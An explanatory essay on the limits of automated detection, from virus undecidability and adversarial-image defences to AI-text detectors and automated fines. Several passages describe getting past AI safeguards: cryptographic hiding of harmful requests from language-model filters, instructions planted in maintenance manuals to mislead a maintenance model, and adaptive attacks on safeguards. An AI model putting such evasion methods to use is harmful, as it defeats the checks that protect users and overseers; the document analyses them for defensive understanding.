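A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, showed that defending against viruses is infeasible in large classes of computer systems. Part of his case is a proof that no detector can separate viruses from harmless programs without ever making a mistake. The argument, as *Cure of Computer Viruses* presents it, assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

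1. Suppose a detector, D, can examine any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. D is itself a program, so someone can write another program, P, that runs D on P's own code.
3. The author of P makes it do the opposite of what D predicts. If D answers "virus", P does nothing. If D answers "harmless", P infects other programs.
4. If D answers "virus", P never infects anything, so D is wrong. If D answers "harmless", P is a virus, so D is wrong again.

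D therefore can't exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, however fast the computer or however much training data it has.

Despite the proof, the operator can choose which mistakes to accept. A detector that flags every program it can't show to be harmless will miss no viruses. It would flag P, which would then do nothing, so the mistake would be a false alarm. But the detector would also flag a lot of useful software.

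The proof also sets no minimum error rate. A detector could misjudge P and still be right about every program that people actually run. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) defines a related task, assessing the risk of a security hazard, and shows that it is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

Cohen's proof doesn't apply to most automated enforcement, because it concerns what programs of any length will do when they run. There are only finitely many possible digital photographs of a given size, so in principle a table could list a decision for each one, although nobody could build a table that big. Facial age checks still make mistakes, because a face doesn't reveal an exact date of birth.

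### Filters outside an AI model

A newer result is about filters for language models. A developer can put a filter between the user and the model to read each prompt, or request, and block the ones that would lead to a harmful answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether an efficient filter can always do this. They make three main assumptions about it:

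- The people who build the filter can send test prompts to the model but can't examine its inner workings, and they don't trust it.
- The filter has to let almost all innocent prompts through. Otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.

The third assumption matters most. Ball and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a developer with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter's technology instead of the untrusted model, and would also need a way to check the filter.

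They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These let someone lock a message quickly, but reading it requires a long calculation that extra computers can't shorten. Cryptographers proposed the first one in 1996. Nobody has proved that such puzzles are secure. A quantum computer could break the original version, though newer versions may resist one.

If these puzzles exist, then for some models no fast filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the model has enough time to uncover a hidden request and the filter doesn't. This resembles end-to-end encryption, with the model as the recipient and its extra computing time as the key.

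Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make AI systems safe, and that developers therefore can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgment. This conclusion is broader than their theorem, which shows that some models have no adequate filter, and they accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is an even broader claim, because the theorem doesn't show that every model has this weakness.

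They reply that weaknesses cryptographers once considered artificial later caused real damage. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had treated as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular model is affected.

The main theorem also does not apply if a developer gives the filter as much computing time as the model, which would roughly double the computation needed for each request. Ball and colleagues also prove theorems about stronger filters, but these apply only if the model helps the malicious user, for example by sharing a secret key.

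Ball and colleagues prove that filtering the model's answers can also fail, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. But the theorem is about answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

### The worst case and the ordinary case

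Cohen's theorem and the filtering theorem show that a detector will fail in some case, but not how often that case occurs or how long an evader would need to find it. The AI Security Institute's tests are better evidence about filters in use, because they measured how long experts took to get past the safeguards.

A flaw that ordinary users would never come across can still matter once somebody shares a prompt that exploits it. The theorems don't predict whether the operator will block that prompt before it spreads.

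### Is it easier to spot an alteration than to see through it?

An operator might try only to detect altered photographs, rather than classify them correctly. An age check, for example, could ask for a document whenever a photograph looked suspicious. Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that many failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence they were facing. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier than correct classification.

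Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt such methods. He considers a system that can either label an image or reject it. The system is robust up to a distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone who had such a system could use it to build a classifier that labels every altered version within ε/2 correctly and never rejects one:

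1. The new classifier receives an altered image that is at most ε/2 from the original.
2. If the system labels this image, the classifier uses that label. It is correct, because the image is well within ε of the original.
3. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts. There must be at least one, because the original is in that range and the system accepts it.
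4. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system's label for it is correct.

The search in step 3 could take an impossibly long time, so this doesn't give anyone a practical classifier. It does show what a claim about detection implies. If a vendor claims to handle changes of up to 8/255 per pixel by rejecting suspicious images, that is equivalent, apart from computing time, to claiming correct labels for all changes of up to 4/255. (The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.)

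Tramèr applied this test to 14 published defences. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. One defence's claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 2.9 in straight-line distance, implied a classifier with the same accuracy for changes of up to 1.45. The best classifier known at the time reached 30%.

Another claimed at least 96% for changes of up to 4/255, which implied at least 96% at 2/255. That would still be remarkable, because the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison gets only 93.6% of unaltered images right.

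This doesn't prove the claims were false, because a classifier that could search without limit might be much better than any that can be run in practice. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction uses no extra data. Most of the designers had also tested their defences only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of those defences.

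More recent claims are more modest and easier to believe. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check the answers of a first, using attacks aimed at both. They set it to reject about 5% of unaltered images. When attackers who knew the design changed each pixel by up to 8/255, 51% to 57% of the altered images that had fooled the first network also got past the second. When the limit was instead on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, about 95% got past the second network on two of the three image collections and 38% on the third.

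Rejection still helps under Tramèr's result, because a system that may reject images can withstand changes twice as large as one that has to label everything. The proof doesn't apply to glasses or stickers. Such patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they change, and that measure lacks a property of distances that step 4 needs.

### What a certified bound promises

Robust accuracy depends on which attacks the testers tried, so a better attack can lower it. A certified bound is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit changes the detector's decision, so it covers even attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet.

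One way to get such a proof is randomized smoothing. Instead of classifying an image once, the operator makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies them all and uses the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, and pB the share that receive the next most common. No change to the image smaller than this straight-line distance can alter the result:

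R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01:

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The formula describes the worst case. Altering an image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Among all classifiers that give 99% of the original cloud the same label, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. The other 1% of the cloud lies beyond that boundary, so the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, or 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. The majority label changes only when the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary, which requires a move of more than 1.16.

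How much change a distance of 1.16 allows per value depends on the size of the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an evader changes every value equally, the guarantee covers changes of about 5/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than 1/255 to each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. Glasses that changed only 500 of the photograph's values by half the brightness range would produce a distance of 0.5 × √500, or about 11, which is far outside the guarantee.

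Certification also takes a lot of computing, because the operator can only estimate pA from a sample. To be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, the operator needs about 690 noisy copies that all receive the same label, so one certified decision takes about as much computing as 690 ordinary ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 hides much of the detail in a photograph, which makes the original task harder. Reducing σ to 0.1 would preserve more detail, but the radius would shrink to 0.23 if the shares stayed the same.

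A certified decision can still be wrong. If the software estimates that a 17-year-old is 26, a certificate guarantees only that small changes to the photograph won't correct the mistake. Certificates also don't cover people who use a site that has no age check, or who hold up a picture of somebody else.

Other certification methods don't use random noise, but the accuracy they have proved is also much lower than the accuracy measured in tests. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 provably labeled 39% of images correctly at a limit of 4/255. The best model without a proof labeled about 79% correctly under attack at the same limit. An operator may reasonably prefer the second model, although a better attack could lower its 79%, while no attack within that limit can lower the proven 39%.

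### Evidence that the evader can't remove

A detector is harder to evade if it measures something that the violation requires. Suppose a road authority photographs number plates at two points 10 km apart, on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. A car that keeps to the limit takes at least six minutes, so one that takes five must have broken it. To avoid detection, a driver who brakes for each camera must also keep the average speed within the limit, which prevents most of the speeding. The driver could still use a false plate to avoid being identified, because the timing shows only that some car was speeding.

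*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tests a physical limit of this kind in industrial monitoring. The software reads an engine's sensors and estimates how many more cycles the engine can run before it fails. An attacker who alters the readings might make a healthy engine seem to need urgent maintenance. But an engine's true remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. A monitor compares each estimate with the engine's recent history and alerts a person if it has changed too much to be plausible.

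The table shows how often attackers could turn data from a healthy engine into a false maintenance order. The fixed attack did not account for the defence, while the adaptive attackers knew each defence and worked around it.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Alarm when the estimate is uncertain | 23.5% | 92.5% |
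| Statistical detector of unusual readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physical limit | 0.6% | 4.6% |

In a test with only the fixed attack, the statistical detector would have looked perfect. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms than the physical limit, on 1.9% of unaltered data compared with 2.7%. But its threshold is based on how unusual the readings are, which has no fixed connection to the engine's condition, so an attacker could change the estimate a great deal while the readings still looked normal.

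The 4.6% applies to an attacker who gets one attempt against an engine whose history has not been tampered with. A patient attacker can lower the estimate in small steps, each of which passes the check and joins the history used to check the next. This succeeded for 63.8% of healthy data. When the researchers updated the reference only at inspections every 25 cycles, the success rate fell to 48.0%, but with inspections every 50 cycles it was 65.5%. The physical law held throughout, but the attacker corrupted the record that the monitor used to apply it.

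An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could do even better by forcing the system to refer 96.1% of decisions to a human. All these results come from simulated engines, so the figures may differ for real ones.

### Finding hidden AI training

Physical evidence could also help enforce rules on AI development. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and some researchers have proposed international limits. An inspector enforcing such rules would need to know whether a data centre's chips are training a model or running one.

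In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine measurements that chips already report, such as power use, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the model or its data. To train a model, a chip has to calculate how to adjust the model's weights as well as produce an output. For the same amount of text, this takes about three times as much computation as producing the output alone. A developer can spread the extra work out or mix it with other tasks, but can't train the model without it.

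In each of five rounds, the researchers themselves designed new disguises for training, then retrained the detector on them. The last column of the table gives the results for disguises they left out of the retraining.

| Round | New disguises | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining, disguise unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes to the chip's workload over time | 6–96% | 59–100% |
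| 2 | Lower memory use, or imitation of other tasks | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with ordinary use of a model | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations, and work spread over several chips | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with full knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After each round, the retrained detector recognised every disguise it had seen. The final version classified 98.2% of all 1,404 runs correctly, across nine kinds of chip. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, even when it had not seen the disguise before. The multi-chip result matters more than the single-chip results because large models need many chips.

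Keeping the detector's inner workings secret helps the operator. In Round 5, evaders who knew them escaped detection up to 94% of the time until the detector was next retrained. Even after retraining, the detector caught one disguise of this type less than half the time if its training hadn't included that disguise.

The false alarm rate was 3.1%, which could be a problem if violations are rare. More than 60% of the runs in the collection were training, but if only one check in 1,000 involved training, the same rates would make about 97% of alarms false. An inspector could reduce that share by watching a chip for hours instead of the 30 seconds used here, but only if the detector's mistakes don't persist over that time.

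Rahman and Tajdari argue that hiding training would be too expensive for the largest developers. A developer that gave it only 5% of each chip's time would need 20 times as many chips or 20 times as long. That seems like a serious deterrent, though the experiments used at most eight chips together, far fewer than a leading developer would use.

The results also assume that the measurements are genuine. The inspector sees only reported energy use, which someone who controls the computer could falsify, so the scheme needs chips that protect and sign their readings. For 49 workloads on one desktop computer, the researchers also measured power at the wall socket, which provides a check on the chip's report without trusting the chip.

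### Requiring proof of permission

An operator can avoid many of these problems by turning away everyone who cannot prove they have permission, instead of relying on a detector, which usually lets people through unless it finds a reason for suspicion.

This approach largely avoids Cohen's problem. A phone that runs only software from approved developers checks each program for an approved developer's digital signature, which a computer can always do, instead of working out whether the program is a virus. An approved developer may still have written something harmful, so the phone's owner now depends on whoever approves developers.

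For an age check, a bank that already knows a customer's date of birth could issue a credential stating that the customer is over 18. The bank signs the statement with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. A 17-year-old may get past a detector by adding noise to a photograph, but any change to the signed statement makes the signature invalid. With common key sizes, the best known way to forge a signature on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so technical skill is of little use here. A large quantum computer could break many current signature schemes, but cryptographers have developed replacements.

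Evaders can still borrow, buy or steal a genuine credential. Of the Australian children who kept a social media account, about one in nine said a parent had helped them get round the restriction, and a signature cannot prevent that kind of help. If one adult lends a credential to 100 teenagers, the system admits all 100 even though nobody has broken the cryptography.

The operator could make credentials harder to lend by comparing the visitor's face with a photograph of the owner. This again relies on a learned detector, although comparing two faces is a better-defined task than guessing an age. Limiting how often someone can use a credential would also help, but it requires tracking that use, which reduces privacy.

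Credential checks also produce false alarms. If 5% of adults have no accepted credential, the website turns away 5% of the adults it should admit. An adult with no documents can't correct the mistake by showing one, as an adult who looks 22 can.

This approach also works only if someone can confirm in advance that a person has permission. A bank can certify a date of birth, but nobody can certify that a private message is innocent before its author writes it. Payments are somewhere in between, because a bank can require the customer's approval for each transfer, but a fraudster may persuade the customer to give it.

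### Adding layers

Operators often combine several checks so that an evader has to get past all of them. If three layers each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three layers share. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other attempts. The share that gets past all three is:

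0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

This is 50 times the first figure, although each layer would miss 10% in both cases if tested alone. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total at 5%. One that missed 10% of attempts, whether or not they exploited the weakness, would cut it to about 0.5%. An operator therefore gains more from adding a layer that works differently than from adding another good layer of the same kind.

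Layers of detection that seem different can share a weakness. Three age-estimation programs from different companies may have learned from similar photographs, and altered images that fool one model often fool another. A VPN can defeat every check that a platform applies only to visitors from one country. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an evader monitored at the chip, cluster and building levels has to avoid detection at all three. But training that is slow enough to avoid suspicion on each chip would also draw less power at the building's meter.

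A layer of defense that stops one attack can make another easier. Besides the check on physical limits, Arunkumar and colleagues built one that compares the decision of a language model that orders maintenance with the decision a fixed rule gives for the same sensor data. If the two differ, the model has to try again. This check cut the success rate of attackers who planted misleading instructions in the maintenance manuals from 29% to zero, but it raised the success rate of attackers who altered the sensor data from 54% to 88%.

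The increase came from cases in which the language model had ordered an inspection as a precaution. The fixed rule treated the false data as accurate, so the check overrode the model and enforced the wrong decision. Using both checks reduced the success rate to 12%, because the physical limit caught most of the false data first.

Extra layers also add false alarms. If each of three layers wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases and any one of them can trigger action, the system flags up to 3% of innocent cases. Requiring all three to agree would reduce false alarms, but an evader would then need to fool only one layer. If each layer independently missed 10% of violations, the system would miss about 27%.

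The 5% in the example is a share of attempts, so it depends on what evaders know. If they learn which weakness the layers have in common, many more of them will use it, and the share of violations that gets through could rise from 5% towards 100% even if no layer gets worse. An operator can look for such weaknesses by having testers attack the whole system at once, since testing one layer at a time can't reveal them.

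## What algorithmic enforcement can be relied on to do

Testing a system as a whole gives an estimate of how many violations get through. Whether that number is acceptable depends on how much harm each violation does.

If 1,000 people each attempt a violation once, and the system stops each attempt with probability 0.99, about 10 will succeed. Ten people driving in a bus lane would delay a few buses, but even one person releasing a lethal virus would be a catastrophe. The chance that the system stops all 1,000 attempts is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

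An enforcement system has a 90% chance of stopping all of N independent attempts if its failure rate per attempt, f, satisfies (1 − f)^N = 0.9, which makes f roughly 0.105 ÷ N.

| Attempts | Successes at a 1% failure rate | Failure rate that gives a 90% chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 95 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 95,000 |

The failure rate also counts attempts that nobody checks, so a low miss rate isn't enough.

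It is also hard to prove that a system is this good. To be 95% confident that a miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a miss, and those attempts have to resemble what real evaders will do. The detector of hidden AI training caught at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip runs. That is excellent for most purposes, but a 0.4% miss rate is still almost 40 times too high for the 1,000 attempts in the table.

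Enforcement against common minor offences can miss far more offenders and still work. Speed cameras reduce serious crashes even though many drivers still speed, and a bus lane can be useful even if the city misses one offender in five.

### An argument that needs near-perfect enforcement

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continuing technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating with each other.

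Some people would use such a weapon even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Punishment can't deter them, so the police would have to intercept them beforehand. If each of the 8,000 tried once, the police would need to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 1 in 76,000 to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

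Bostrom describes a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total.

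This design addresses several weaknesses of ordinary enforcement. Coverage is nearly complete, because people may take the tag off only where other sensors are watching. Preparations for an attack may last for weeks, giving the software many chances to detect them. A false alarm usually leads to a question rather than an arrest. But the software is still a learned detector, and the people it is most important to catch would wear the tag all day and could learn what prompts an officer to call. Bostrom accepts that success depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from lawful activity. He thinks current technology could protect against a considerable share of these dangers, though he does not base this on measurements.

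Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't judge whether the Panopticon's benefits would outweigh its dangers. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the data would be a partial safeguard. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as running background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. Checking the customers of a few suppliers is much easier than classifying the behaviour of 8 billion people, but it wouldn't help against a weapon made from common materials.

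The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that people would have to give up political liberty if even a small chance of the hypothesis being true required surveillance of everyone. A reader of the essay correctly replied that Bostrom's claim is conditional. Bostrom says that universal surveillance would be necessary if, for example, a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, and that the strength of the case for it depends on how probable the hypothesis is. But he also argues that such a system takes years to build and may have to exist before the danger appears, in which case people would lose some liberty without knowing whether they needed to.

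The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance, according to a summary of his *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, points out that totalitarian rule may increase the number of people who want destruction. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after persecution in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel isn't evidence of how large the effect would be, but if surveillance drove another 8,000 people to want destruction, the tolerable failure rate would halve to about 1 in 152,000. Ćirković proposes adding to Bostrom's proposals by mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones.

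### Who gets caught

When skilled evaders escape, penalties fall mostly on unskilled violators and innocent people. Suppose a system checks 1,000 violators and 9,000 innocent people. It catches 5% of the skilled violators and 90% of the unskilled ones, and it wrongly flags 1% of the innocent people. The table compares the results when 200 of the violators are skilled with the results after a shared tool has raised that number to 900.

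| | 200 skilled violators | 900 skilled violators |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled violators flagged | 10 | 45 |
| Unskilled violators flagged | 720 | 90 |
| Innocent people flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Innocent share of everyone flagged | 11% | 40% |

The chance of a false alarm is the same in both columns, but a flag is much weaker evidence of guilt in the second. The flags also mislead the operator about who breaks the rule. In the first column, skilled people make up 20% of violators but only about 1% of those the system flags.

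### AI-text detectors in education

False alarms can also fall unevenly among innocent people. The best-known example comes from software that schools and universities use to find essays that an AI system wrote. In a poll, 43% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used such a detector in the 2024–25 school year, according to The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?*

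In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test (Do, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, 2026). The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025, which reprints the study). One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, 2025).

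The likely reason is that these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged significantly fewer of them. A student who used AI to polish an essay could therefore be less likely to be flagged than one who hadn't.

Those results are out of date because the detectors have changed. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, both before and after a native speaker edited them. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as free of AI, the false alarm rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The table shows five of these detectors.

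| Detector | False alarms on the original | False alarms after human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Human editing raised the false alarm rate of Fast-DetectGPT and lowered that of MAGE, so both detectors respond to style as well as to who or what wrote the text. Park and colleagues ran the detectors on their default settings, some of which clearly didn't suit these texts, and didn't test the commercial products that universities buy. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. A low false alarm rate doesn't measure how often a detector misses machine-written text.

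Commercial detectors seem to do better, at least with cautious settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false alarm rates. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted less confident results and essays it labelled a mixture of human and AI writing. The rates were also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of essays and its mistakes were independent, an honest applicant with five essays would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one flag.

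Other figures for the same products are hard to reconcile. Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*, which summarizes an analysis in *Nature*, reports that a 2025 study found GPTZero wrongly flagged about 16% of human essays. Pangram claims a false alarm rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000 documents, for its latest model (Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*). Differences in versions, settings and texts may explain much of the gap, so a university can't assume that either figure applies to its students.

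A low average can also hide differences between groups. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap is small, and results from a detector that old are poor evidence about current products. Buyers can't know whether a current product has a similar gap unless someone measures it.

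### Universities respond

Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that the detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and that the university estimated in a memo that almost 1,500 of these were false alarms. The university based this estimate on an assumed 1% false alarm rate, not a count of actual mistakes. The false alarm rate Pangram claims would give an estimate of about six.

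A third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's score was the only evidence. Some of these students may have been guilty, but even a correct flag may be useless to a university without other evidence.

Many universities use Turnitin's plagiarism software. Vanderbilt turned off the company's AI detector in 2023, and Yale has disabled it too. Louisiana State University still uses the detector but acknowledges that it can raise false alarms and miss AI-written work, according to WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026).

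Detectors can also change how honest people write. Qazinform describes a chemistry student, Lauren Jager, who found that online detectors rated her own application essays as almost entirely AI-generated. She had broken no rule, but to protect her application she rewrote one essay in a less polished style until the scores fell, as someone trying to evade detection would.

### Fines, flags and appeals

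Automated fines raise similar problems on a larger scale. In *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, Nott reports that cameras on two New York bus routes wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles for blocking bus lanes, including more than 870 that were legally parked. The transit agency blamed programming and mapping errors, cancelled the tickets and promised refunds.

In deciding how much weight to give an automated result, a court or university can consider what share of the system's flags are correct, which depends on how common violations are as well as on the system's accuracy. It also matters whether a person can check the result. A hearing officer can see a number plate and a bus lane in a photograph, but the New York errors show that a clear photograph may not be enough, because the system's map can be wrong. Nott suggests that courts ask how the operator configured the system, whether its location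 data were accurate and what human review took place.

A text detector's score is harder to check. Chambers and Kelley point out that plagiarism software can show the source a student copied, whereas an AI detector returns only a label and a probability. That is a good reason to treat the score as a prompt for questions rather than proof of cheating. Turnitin and Pangram both say their results shouldn't decide a case by themselves.

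Nott complains that the burden of proof often shifts to the vehicle's owner, who has to notice the mistake, gather evidence and contest the ticket. This can be defended when fines are small and the system is nearly always right, since fully proving every ticket might cost more than the fine. But the operator holds the maps, settings and test results, while a driver sees only one ticket and can't tell that 3,800 others share its error. It would be fairer to require the operator to show that the system was working properly before the driver had to answer. The problem is worse for students accused of using AI, because drafts and notes can show that they did a lot of work but can't prove that they never used it.

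An appeal also has to be quick and cheap enough to use. If contesting a $50 fine takes four hours, many innocent drivers will pay, and the operator may wrongly take the lack of appeals as a sign that the system is accurate. Louisiana State received 1,488 misconduct cases of all kinds in the autumn of 2025, and 693 were still open in mid-January. One student waiting for a decision had no credit for her course and feared losing two scholarships. The Independent describes a University of North Georgia student who used a spell-checker her university recommended, went through a six-month process as a result, and lost her scholarship.

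The person who hears the appeal must be willing to overrule the software. Turnitin rated an Adelphi University student's essay as 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors rated it as entirely human. In January 2026 a New York court annulled the university's finding because both the basis for the decision and the appeal process had problems, according to Tan and Cheong's *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary*.

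### Should enforcement stay inefficient?

Better appeals would reduce the harm from mistakes, but some critics object to automated enforcement even when it is accurate. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators wrote many laws assuming the police would enforce them only some of the time. In an earlier experiment, they found that continuous automated checks of a typical driver's speed could produce more than 500 tickets for a one-hour commute. On a normal day, that route had at most two police cars.

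Under one proposal, a government that automates one part of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action) should deliberately keep a proportionate amount of inefficiency and human judgement elsewhere. In Modesto, California, for example, a police officer reviewed about 40 red-light camera cases each morning and rejected around 20% of them, often because he couldn't identify the driver. Iowa City went further and banned automated traffic enforcement unless an officer saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot. This preserves human judgement but gives up most of the benefit of using a camera.

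Human review is prone to what researchers call automation bias. People tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect it is malfunctioning, and an officer who approves every case for this reason adds delay but little protection.

One argument for consistent automated enforcement is that police officers can misuse their discretion. Hartzog and colleagues cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who notes that discretion leaves room for racial stereotyping and that officers often use a traffic violation as a pretext to look for other crimes. A camera that tickets every speeding car does so regardless of the driver's race, and widespread use of cameras could eliminate many pretextual stops. Cameras wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because an operator that put most of them in one neighbourhood would mainly fine the people who drive there.

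Consistency doesn't require 500 tickets either. A legislature could allow only one fine per trip, set a margin above the limit or reduce the fine, and everyone would get the same leniency. Hartzog and colleagues are reluctant to fix rules of forgiveness in advance, because designers can't foresee every good excuse, such as rushing a sick passenger to hospital. This is a convincing reason for human review and appeals, but a weaker one for leaving the detector easy to fool, because the drivers who know how to fool it aren't necessarily the ones with good excuses.

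### Evasion as protection from the state

Hartzog and colleagues see value in countermeasures against surveillance and think the law should sometimes explicitly allow them. Joh uses the term "privacy protests" for evasion by people who object to surveillance and have no crime to hide. But a mask that protects a peaceful protester from face recognition can also protect a bank robber. Brittle systems therefore protect offenders as well as dissidents, while more robust systems might be misused by a worse government.

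The brittleness of automated detectors may give dissidents little protection, because a government can silence its critics without catching all of them, just as a road authority can deter speeding without catching every speeding driver. If each protest organiser had a 20% chance of going to prison in any year, only about a third would stay free for five years, and many other people would decide not to organise anything. A detector can therefore frighten a population even if it is far too unreliable to stop one determined terrorist.

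Evasion also protects people unequally. An expert may be able to hide from a hostile government when a frightened relative or an elderly neighbour can't. Ready-made tools protect more people, but China's experience with VPNs suggests that most people don't use such tools until they lose something they already value. Legal limits, such as requiring a warrant or deleting records, protect even people with no technical skill. But a government can ignore or repeal those limits, and evasion may then be the only protection left. Deleting records early helps whether or not those limits last, because a later government can't search photographs that no longer exist.

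### What a reliability claim must state

Whether people want a system to be strong or limited, they need to know what it can do. They can't learn that from a statement that a detector is "99% accurate". A credible claim has to include at least five things.

| Item | What the operator should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of violations that the system checks, and how anyone estimated it | A perfect detector that checks half of violations stops at most half |
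| The evader's knowledge | Whether testers had the design, the scores, only the decisions or nothing, and how many attempts they could make | A detector may resist strangers and fail against someone who has studied it |
| Adaptive test results | The miss rate under the most successful attack | Language models that resisted almost every first attempt gave way more often over 15 rounds |
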